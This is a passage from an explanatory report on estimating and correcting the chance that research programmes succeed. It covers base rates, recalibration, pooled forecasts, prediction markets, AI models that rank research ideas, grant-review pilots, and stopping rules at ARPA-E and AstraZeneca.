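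Working in odds also shows how strong the evidence must be to justify the team's figure. Raising the estimate from 10% to 50% requires evidence nine times as common among successful approaches as among failed ones. Even a pilot that every successful approach passed would be enough only if at most one in nine failed approaches also passed.

The method overestimates the chance of success when failures go unrecorded. If half of the 90 failed approaches were missing from the record, the base rate would appear to be 10 in 55, or 18%. A forecaster can also rely too heavily on the base rate. Giving every clinical trial the same chance of success would ignore what investigators know about which trials are more promising.

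### Which cases are comparable

Suppose a mathematician in late 2026 wants to know the chance that an AI system will solve an open problem she cares about. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model obtained results on 372 of the 4,000 problems it was given, and that 63% of these results were full solutions. The 372 problems included 90 from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics. An earlier OpenAI announcement had reported a success rate of 45%.

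In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in mathematical papers had been resolved in the previous six months.

The last column of the table supposes that the mathematician has some evidence that her problem is unusually tractable, enough to triple the odds.

| Comparison class | Share solved | Estimate after tripling the odds |
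|---|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave its model, full solutions only | 5.9% | 16% |
| The same problems, counting partial results | 9.3% | 24% |
| The AI-compiled top 500 | 18% | 40% |
| The 100 most-discussed problems, over six months | 32% | 59% |
| OpenAI's earlier announcement | 45% | 71% |

She could defend any estimate from 16% to 71% with the same evidence about her problem. The right reference class depends partly on what she is deciding. The 4,000 problems are a good guide if she is deciding whether to give the problem to a model for an afternoon, because Leech and colleagues report that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. She should pay more attention to the 32 in 100 before spending five years on a famous problem, since somebody else may solve it first.

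Even a carefully chosen base rate can go out of date. djbinder found that 32 of the 100 problems were solved in those six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier rate was therefore less than one problem a year, and a forecaster who relied on it would have expected at most half a problem to be solved in the six months. No reasonable adjustment for the details of a particular problem would have corrected an error that large.

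A base rate of zero is especially risky to rely on. Even if the true success rate stays the same, zero successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a rate as high as 14%, and the rate can also change. Before the autumn's results, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had not solved any problem in the two hardest categories tracked by Epoch AI. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of internal Claude models.

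Recent cases are more relevant, but they are fewer and can also mislead. If 32% of the remaining famous problems were solved every six months, 54% would be solved within a year. The easier ones may have been solved first, which would slow the pace, while better models would speed it up. Recorded dates may also be wrong. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that one website changed 111 of Paul Erdős's problems from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had noticed.

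Success rates in drug development change slowly, so ten years of trials can be a useful guide to a new programme's chances. Past rates are hardest to apply to programmes that depend on a new technique, because the technique may have changed the odds.

### A forecaster's own record

A forecaster with enough finished projects can correct her estimates using her own record. This is called recalibration. She writes down each forecast before the work starts and, once the results are in, finds out how often events happened when she gave them a particular probability. Here is an invented record of 60 forecasts by a laboratory director:

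| Her forecast of success | Projects | Succeeded | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 70% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Her forecasts averaged 60%, but only a third of the projects succeeded. When she next says 70%, her funder should read it as 40%. If the funder stops projects with less than a 50% chance of success, the correction would change the decision from continuing to stopping.

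Correcting all 60 forecasts improves their Brier score from 0.27 to about 0.20. Some of that improvement is illusory, because the correction is tested on the same projects it was derived from. Each row also contains too few projects to estimate the success rate precisely. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

Dividing all her odds by 3.5 is a simpler correction and is less sensitive to luck in any one row. It turns forecasts of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% into 11%, 22%, 40% and 72%. These are close to the record except for the 90% forecasts, where ten projects are too few to show whether 60% or 72% is the better figure.

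Most researchers will never have 60 results. The trial investigators overestimated their chances by 16 percentage points on average. A researcher would need about 75 finished projects to have an 80% chance of detecting an error of that size in her own forecasts, which would take nearly 40 years at two projects a year.

A researcher can collect results faster by forecasting smaller events, such as whether the next experiment will work or whether a prototype will be ready by June. A research institute can also pool the records of all its staff and apply a shared correction until each person has enough results for their own. But someone who overestimates the odds of an experiment working by a factor of two may be much further off about a breakthrough, and a correction based on experiments wouldn't account for that.

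AI systems can build up a record much more quickly. The model that attempted 87 conjectures in geometric analysis overstated its odds of success 14-fold. Dividing its odds by 14 would turn a forecast of 80% into 22%. But this correction applies only to that model, in that field, on conjectures it picked itself, and a newer model would need its own correction.

### Combining several forecasts

Averaging several people's forecasts removes errors that differ between them but leaves the errors they share. If n forecasters are chosen at random, the average squared error of their combined forecast is:

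shared error² + variance between forecasters / n

In the flu vaccination study that Bowen reanalysed, averaging five forecasts would reduce the average squared error from 64 to about 18, and averaging 50 would reduce it to about 7. In the gym study, where forecasters shared nearly all the error, averaging five forecasts would reduce it only from 6.0 to 5.5.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) also tested pooling in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They showed people short descriptions of research ideas in management and asked which of four tiers of journal had published the work. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Journal editors and editorial board members were right 36.2% of the time individually and 41.6% by majority vote. For junior researchers the figures were 31.7% and 40.8%, so majority voting nearly eliminated the difference between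 the two groups. Both majority figures exclude ideas with tied votes, which probably makes pooling look slightly better than it was.

A prediction market combines forecasts by letting people trade on them. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a published experiment replicates. A price of 60 cents then implies about a 60% chance of replication. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so people with better information have a reason to trade.

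Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran prediction markets on whether psychology experiments would replicate, reported in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 29 of 41 replications (71%), compared with 58% for a survey of the traders beforehand. But the average price was 55 cents, which implies a 55% chance of success, and only 39% of the experiments replicated. The markets were better at distinguishing which experiments would replicate than at estimating how many would, so a funder would still have needed to adjust the prices downward before using them as probabilities.

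Markets are harder to use for research programmes that may take decades. At an interest rate of 5%, a contract with a 40% chance of paying $1 in ten years is worth only about 25 cents today. A trader who pays more could do better by putting the money in a bank. Contracts on what a programme will achieve within two years would avoid most of this problem, but their prices would only estimate the chance of those short-term results.

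Giving more weight to forecasters with good records can help too, as DellaVigna and Vivalt's results suggest. But a good record may not carry over to a field that changes quickly, as the superforecasters' predictions about AI showed.

### Scoring projects by a fixed rule

Experts often judge a project's individual features well but combine them inconsistently, so a fixed rule can do the combining instead. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, by Thomas Åstebro and Derek Koehler, concludes from earlier research that statistical models at least match intuitive judgement and usually beat it. Even a crude rule that gives every feature equal weight often works about as well as one that uses the best calculated weights.

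One study compared 51 experienced venture capitalists with a model of their own judgements that gave every factor equal weight. The model classified 60% of early-stage ventures correctly. The investors' average accuracy ranged from 17.1% to 39.5%, and only one investor matched the model. The model applied the same rule to every venture, which people rarely do, and used no information that the investors lacked.

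Åstebro and Koehler expected a smaller advantage over the experts who assessed inventors' ideas, because those experts already worked through a fixed list of 37 attributes. They also had thousands of past reviews to consult, and inventors were paying for their advice. The experts ranked the ideas well, but their forecasts were too high overall and too close to 0% or 100%.

Åstebro and Koehler attribute errors in forecasting success to neglect of base rates and of how predictable success is. People who neglect base rates overestimate the chances when success is rare and underestimate them when it is common. Those who neglect predictability make forecasts that are too extreme when outcomes are hard to predict. In research aimed at a breakthrough, success is both rare and hard to predict, so forecasts will probably contain both errors.

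Åstebro and Koehler propose letting experts rank projects but taking the probabilities of success from past results. Suppose an agency has 500 finished projects, of which 50 succeeded, and sorts them into fifths by the scores experts gave them at the start. The top fifth contains 25 successes and the bottom fifth contains two, so the scores help to tell projects apart. A new project that would rank in the top fifth is given a 25% chance of success, even if the expert who scored it feels 70% sure.

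A rule based on past projects works for inventions because so many have been evaluated, including more than 13,000 between 1976 and 2000 by the Canadian programme that Åstebro and Koehler studied. A funder of fusion research has no comparable archive. Such a rule may also penalise novelty, and Frankel and colleagues found that the novel drugs that won approval earned more than other drugs. A funder that screens by the rule could improve its average forecast but lose some of its most valuable projects.

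### Training AI systems to judge ideas

Language models can learn from thousands of past research results and pick up features that nobody thought to list. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected ideas for improving language-processing systems from papers that reported scores on standard tests. They gave models a research goal and two ideas, and asked which idea had scored higher.

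Each model compared every pair in both orders, and an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times, so random guessing would score 25%. A small model trained on about 10,600 pairs was right on 77.1% of new pairs. GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model that newer ones have since overtaken, was right on 61.1%.

The advantage didn't always carry over to other fields. On pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, the same small model scored 45.7%, nearly the same as GPT-5. A version trained to explain its reasoning scored 67.5% on a separate collection of ideas from several domains, but its explanations had become superficial. It sometimes picked an idea for being "more recent" although the descriptions contained no dates.

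A funder would also face a harder task than these models did. Every idea in the collection had worked well enough for somebody to publish a score, and the main dataset left out pairs with very similar scores. In the main test, the training and test ideas came from the same years, but a funder has to judge ideas newer than any in the training data.

Choosing the better of two ideas also doesn't establish whether either is worth continuing. To estimate a new idea's chance of success, the funder could have a model compare it with a hundred finished ones and check how often ideas of similar rank had succeeded, as in the screening example. Mule and colleagues haven't tested their models this way, and acknowledge that they need more experiments to show how much the comparisons would help researchers choose ideas.

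Gong and colleagues trained models that attach probabilities to their answers. Their best model for management research identified the right journal tier 59.2% of the time, well above the majority vote of editors and board members. Across eight social sciences, the confidence of one of their trained models differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.5's differed by about 63. When the trained models answered only the 10% of cases they were most confident about, they were right 94.6% of the time on average.

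These models learned which ideas prestigious journals publish, and those can be very different from the ideas that are right. A model trained on psychiatry journals from 2005 might well have rated candidate-gene studies of depression highly. Calibration also drifted. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 assigned about 50% too many recent papers to the top tier, probably because the best journals had become more selective.

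### A trial in grant review

Most grant reviewers give scores that combine how likely a project is to work with how much it would matter. In 2023, the Federation of American Scientists and the forecasting platform Metaculus tried asking reviewers to judge these separately. Nineteen experts each reviewed one of five proposals for large life science projects, assuming it would receive $50 million over five years. Each proposal had one milestone that its authors felt confident of reaching and one that was more ambitious.

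Reviewers estimated the chance of reaching each milestone before 2031, then predicted how a later panel would score its scientific impact and its social impact, each from 1 to 10. Each extra point means twice as much impact, because a few research results matter far more than the rest.

When the second milestone builds on the first and its value includes the first's, the expected value of the proposal is:

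u₁P₁ + (u₂ − u₁)P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the chances of reaching the milestones, and u₁ and u₂ are their values, converted from the impact scores. For one proposal, reviewers on average gave the first milestone an 88% chance and the second a 36% chance. Their average impact scores convert to values of about 49 and 246, so the expected value is about 114. More than 60% of that comes from the less likely milestone.

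If the true chance of reaching the second milestone were 18% instead of 36%, the proposal would lose about 31% of its expected value. If the reviewers had rated every impact one point too high, the true value would be half what they calculated. The Federation had asked life scientists to rate an average grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on the same scale, and their scores for scientific impact had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, equivalent to a factor of nearly three. Correcting the success estimates would therefore fix only part of the problem for a funder choosing between proposals.

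When neither milestone depends on the other, the expected value is u₁P₁ + u₂P₂. The pilot report and Wu and Dworkin's *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* both subtract (u₁ + u₂)P₁P₂ from this, which is an algebraic mistake. With their formula, two milestones that were certain to succeed would have an expected value of zero. For the one proposal in the pilot that clearly had independent milestones, the mistake would reduce the expected value from about 61 to about 34.

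Wu and Dworkin also describe an approach from the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan, which splits the success estimate into the chance that the result is possible in nature and the chance that the proposed method will achieve it if so. If these are 50% and 40%, the overall chance is 20%. If the method fails, the chance that the result is possible falls to 37.5%. A second method that is just as good as the first then has a 15% chance of success, and a team that still estimates 20% has treated the failure as evidence only about the first method.

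About two thirds of the reviewers liked the process or thought it worth pursuing, leaving aside complaints about the proposals themselves. Some liked having to consider feasibility and impact separately, because doubts about one can lower a reviewer's opinion of the other. Others felt they were guessing, mainly because the proposals were only a few pages long and gave little detail about methods.

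The pilot showed that reviewers could use the system, but not that it led to better decisions. It had no control group, and its organisers had no grants to give. Reviewers expected between five and six of the ten milestones to succeed if the projects received funding. Nobody will learn whether the forecasts were right for proposals that are never funded.

### When the estimate decides who gets the money

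People who know that a number will decide funding have a reason to distort it. One reviewer in the pilot noticed that applicants could improve their odds by proposing vaguer milestones. A promise to "publish promising new interactions", for example, leaves the applicants to decide what counts as promising. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that programme managers or reviewers should define the milestones, with applicants' help if necessary.

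Paying applicants for accurate forecasts is unlikely to keep them honest. Suppose an agency offers an applicant a $10,000 bonus, minus $10,000 times the squared error of her forecast. If she believes her project has a 20% chance of success but reports 40%, her expected bonus falls by $400. But if reporting the higher figure raises her chance of winning a $500,000 grant by even one percentage point, she gains $5,000 on average.

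A correction based on past applicants would help only until new applicants learned about it. If a funding agency divides every stated chance of success by three, applicants can triple the chance they state. The agency could instead base the correction on each applicant's own record, but few have finished enough projects for this, and new researchers have finished none. Getting the estimate from people who don't benefit from the grant is safer.

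Reviewers can have interests too, such as a rival project of their own. Taking the median of several forecasts limits how far any one reviewer can shift the result. If five honest reviewers say 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, both the median and the average are 30%. If the reviewer who said 40% dishonestly says 1% instead, the average falls to about 22%, but the median falls only to 25%. The median offers little protection if most of the panel belongs to the same competing school.

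When a funding agency rejects a proposal because a reviewer gave it a low chance of success, that forecast goes untested. The agency could fund a few proposals by lottery, regardless of their forecasts, and score the reviewers on the results. It would spend some money on projects that looked weak, but it would also find out how often such projects succeed, which it can't learn from the ones it chose to fund.

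The Federation of American Scientists suggests that US science agencies begin by collecting forecasts without letting them affect decisions. That would build the records that most of these corrections need. It wouldn't show how much people would distort their forecasts once money depended on them, so an agency would also have to let forecasts influence funding decisions in some randomly chosen rounds and compare their accuracy with that of forecasts from the other rounds.

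## Stopping rules and independent reviewers

A funder who can't correct a team's estimate of success can still make the decision to stop less dependent on it. The funder can set in advance a result the team must reach to continue, as Hannun's team did with its target of $5 a gallon, or can give the decision to someone outside the team. The experiments on these arrangements concern new products, and the evidence from real organisations comes mainly from energy research and drug development. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test on long research programmes.

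### Five aids for senior managers

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, put senior executives in charge of an imaginary product launch that went badly, then tested five decision aids meant to help them stop. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that about a third of the control group kept the product, compared with 45% to 100% of managers in the other conditions.

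Better information did little to help, and neither did asking managers at launch to choose their own stopping rule. Committing them at launch to a rule that was already fixed worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the later decision worked slightly better still. Neither approach brought commitment down to the level of the control group.

Better information may have failed because managers interpreted it in light of their existing beliefs, as people did in the later truck valve experiment. The rules managers chose for themselves failed because some managers ignored them.

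A new decision-maker may need to have no prior beliefs about the project, since first opinions can distort later ones. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend choosing such a person. For a research funder, that would rule out the reviewers who recommended the original grant, and in a small field it might rule out almost everyone who understands the work. Biyalogorsky and colleagues also cite a study of commercial lending in which changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

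Replacing the decision maker isn't always necessary. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) gave people their initial information as "real options", which present a project as a series of choices where a first investment buys the chance to expand or leave once some uncertainty is resolved. People who had assessed the project in this form saw later bad news as more negative and more important, and they escalated their commitment less than newcomers did. Perhaps they had learned from the original plan which event to watch for. If so, a funder could keep the person who knows the project best, provided the plan named the results on which continuation would depend.

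### Writing a rule for research

A stopping rule for research needs a result that an outsider can observe and a date by which it should appear. Before the work starts, the funder also needs agreed estimates of how likely that result is to appear by then if the approach works, and how likely if it doesn't.

Suppose the evidence gives a new type of battery a 30% chance of working. The milestone is a prototype that survives 1,000 charges by the end of next year. The team would have an 80% chance of reaching it if the approach works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Of 100 such approaches, 30 work and 70 don't. Six of the 30 miss the milestone, as do 56 of the 70. After a miss, the chance that the approach works is therefore 6 in 62, or about 10%. In odds:

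odds after a miss = starting odds × (1 − h) / (1 − f)

Here h is the chance of reaching the milestone if the approach works, and f is the chance of reaching it if the approach doesn't work. The starting odds that the approach works are 3 to 7. Missing the milestone divides those odds by four, while reaching it multiplies them by four and raises the estimated chance that the approach works to 63%.

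If the stopping threshold is 20%, the team should stop after a miss and continue after a success, whatever their starting estimate between about 6% and 50%. An enthusiast who says 45% and a sceptic who says 10% can therefore agree on the rule without settling their argument, as long as they agree on the threshold and the two probabilities. With the 4.8% threshold from the bandit example, one miss wouldn't justify stopping, but a second, independent miss would lower the estimate to 2.6%.

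Some milestones are much more useful than others, as these invented cases show. All start from 30%.

| Milestone | Chance if the approach works | Chance if it doesn't | Estimate after reaching it | Estimate after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Too easy | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Too hard | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |

Missing the easy milestone is as bad a sign as missing the informative one, but four out of five hopeless approaches will reach it. Missing the hard milestone leaves the estimated chance of success above 20%, so it wouldn't justify stopping. Teams that negotiate their own milestones have an obvious reason to prefer easy ones.

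The deadline in a stopping rule matters as much as the result it requires. Only 13% of the clinical trials in the investigators' survey finished on time, so a missed deadline may be stronger evidence of an unrealistic schedule than of a bad idea. If an overoptimistic schedule gives a sound approach only a 40% chance of meeting the deadline, and a hopeless approach a 10% chance, a miss lowers the estimated probability that the approach is sound from 30% to 22%, rather than to 10%. A funder would do better to base the deadline on how long comparable work has taken.

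### Movable milestones at ARPA-E

ARPA-E is a US government agency that funds energy research that industry is unlikely to support alone. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), its programme directors meet each team every quarter and rate the project green, yellow or red. Red means the team has missed important "go/no-go" milestones and may not recover. The law also requires directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the same report.

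The agency seldom stops a project early. About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, but only 25 of 440 (6%) ended early. Directors and teams often changed the milestones instead. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and that figure leaves out many changes to targets and dates. If a team missed a milestone because it was too ambitious, the director might lower, postpone or drop it. On average, projects received an extra $0.2 million and half a year.

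This flexibility may be wise, because a director who asks why a team missed its target can find out that the lead scientist was ill, which a fixed rule would ignore. But an optimistic team can use the same conversation to explain away a real failure. The National Academies could not tell whether the changes helped, because they had no record of the reasons for them and no comparison group.

ARPA-E also offers a rough test of new decision-makers, because its directors normally serve three years. About 70% of projects changed directors at least once. Those projects were no more likely to end early, after allowing for the type of organisation, the size of the award and the planned length. This is weak evidence against the result of the executives' experiment, because there were only 25 early endings and the analysis would probably have missed even a doubling of the rate. Projects that end early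 also have less time to change directors.

In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found from the agency's internal data that staff changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects with a reduced budget or a shortened timeline were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects of similar final size. This may be because staff cut the weaker projects, but a team that unexpectedly loses its final year may also have had no time to finish its papers.

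### AstraZeneca before and after

The drug company AstraZeneca reorganised its research in 2011 after several bad years. According to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), it had been bringing more compounds than average into late-stage development, but they failed at a higher rate. That is what we would expect from a company that rewarded staff for moving drugs forward. Under the new framework, the company assessed whether each drug had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential, and encouraged staff to seek the truth about it.

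The share of AstraZeneca's drug candidates that made it from selection to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* gives an industry average of 6%. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from stopping weak projects sooner, because AstraZeneca also changed how it chose targets and tested safety. The company reorganised after an unusually poor period, so its results might have improved somewhat anyway.

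A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more drugs. Suppose a company has 100 candidates, of which four would succeed. If stricter early reviews remove 80 of them, including one of the four, the success rate rises from 4% to 15% while the number of successful drugs falls from four to three. The company may still be better off, since it saves the cost of developing 80 candidates, but you can't tell from the success rate alone.

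BioCentury also notes that AstraZeneca's figures cover conventional types of drug aimed at well-established targets. It considers novel biology, which is closer to breakthrough research, a better test.

### Reviews that deepen commitment

Many companies divide development into stages separated by "gates", where a project needs approval to continue. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied how projects at the former mobile phone maker Sony Ericsson kept passing gates meant to limit commitment. In the early stages, too much was uncertain for anyone to disprove a business case. Later, when better evidence was available, people were concentrating on finishing and reluctant to update the case. If someone did revise it downwards, the project attracted more attention from the organisation, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same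 patterns at a second company.

Passing an early gate that nearly every project can pass is almost no evidence that a project is sound, yet a manager may later cite it as evidence. This problem is especially likely in breakthrough research, because its early stages are so uncertain. Managers may also feel more loyal to such research. Schmidt and Calantone, in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, had managers decide at each stage whether to continue an innovative or a more ordinary product. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite their work as showing that innovative projects tend to attract a high level of commitment, which often leads to continued investment in failing ones.

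Gates can also discourage honest estimates. Fusfeld, in *TVP*, a guide to innovation metrics for companies, recommends using the probability of success to decide which projects pass. He writes that it should hold steady or rise as a project advances, and that projects whose probability falls should most likely end. But a well-calibrated estimate must sometimes fall. In the battery example, the team misses the milestone 62% of the time, and the estimate then falls. A project leader who knows that any fall will probably end her project has a strong reason not to report it. Fusfeld also warns that people may manipulate the figure to push favourite projects through, and that early predictions can become hard to change.

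Even a clear stopping rule can encourage people to continue if results fall just short of its minimum. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave MBA students a version of the valve exercise. Some learned that the valve needed at least 25% of the market, while others had no minimum. Both groups then learned that its share had slipped to 23.75%. Of the students with the rule, 72.6% kept the valve, compared with 50.8% of those without it.

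The difference was largest among students who had not launched the valve themselves. Of these, 68.8% of those with the rule kept the valve, compared with 35.5% of those without it. Combining a fixed rule with a new decision-maker, the two aids that had worked best for the executives, made matters worse here. When Liang repeated the exercise with a minimum of 10% and a share of 9.5%, students who had not launched the valve again kept it more often with the rule (56% against 25%). In the first exercise, students with a rule saw the results as less bad and the goal as easier to reach, which suggests that they had begun to treat the minimum as the target.

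Liang tested only narrow misses, so a rule may still help when a product falls far short. A narrow miss in research can be a weaker sign of failure than a wide one. But the students were free to disregard the rule. A funder could remove that freedom by letting the money run out on the milestone date unless a new panel votes to renew it. The panel could still excuse a narrow miss, but it would have to justify spending more.

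Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that companies that drop projects midway usually release money in stages, employ managers to oversee the whole set of projects, and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently. These companies also run more projects, so a manager who stops one can more easily see where else the money could go. The study doesn't show that these arrangements caused companies to stop projects, since a company with many projects has more reason both to adopt such arrangements and to drop its weaker projects.

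### Sound programmes that run late

Any rule strict enough to end hopeless programmes will also end some good ones. In the bandit example, a team that starts with a 10% estimate should stop after four years without a breakthrough, even though a good approach has a 45% chance of producing none in that time.

The losses grow when a programme has to pass several milestones. Suppose it faces one like the battery team's at the end of each of its four years, and the results are independent.

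| Rule | Sound programmes that survive | Hopeless programmes that survive | Average time spent on a hopeless programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first miss | 41% | 0.2% | 1.2 years |
| Stop at the second miss | 82% | 2.7% | 2.5 years |

Allowing one miss doubles the number of sound programmes that survive, but it also doubles the time spent on hopeless ones. The second chance helps less if a programme keeps missing dates for the same reason, such as its planners having underestimated the work. *Get fat fast* examines this situation, where new tasks keep emerging and the team is smaller than planned, to see whether stage gates lead companies to drop projects that could have succeeded.

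The National Academies cite an argument by Manso (2011) that strict termination suits research that improves a known technology, whereas the search for an entirely new one needs long time horizons and tolerance of early failure. The example gives a rough idea of how much work that tolerance adds. If 30 of 100 programmes are sound, allowing one miss saves about 12 more of them and adds about 112 years of work across all 100, or nine years for each sound programme saved. The extra work is justified for a breakthrough worth decades of other work, but not for a minor improvement.
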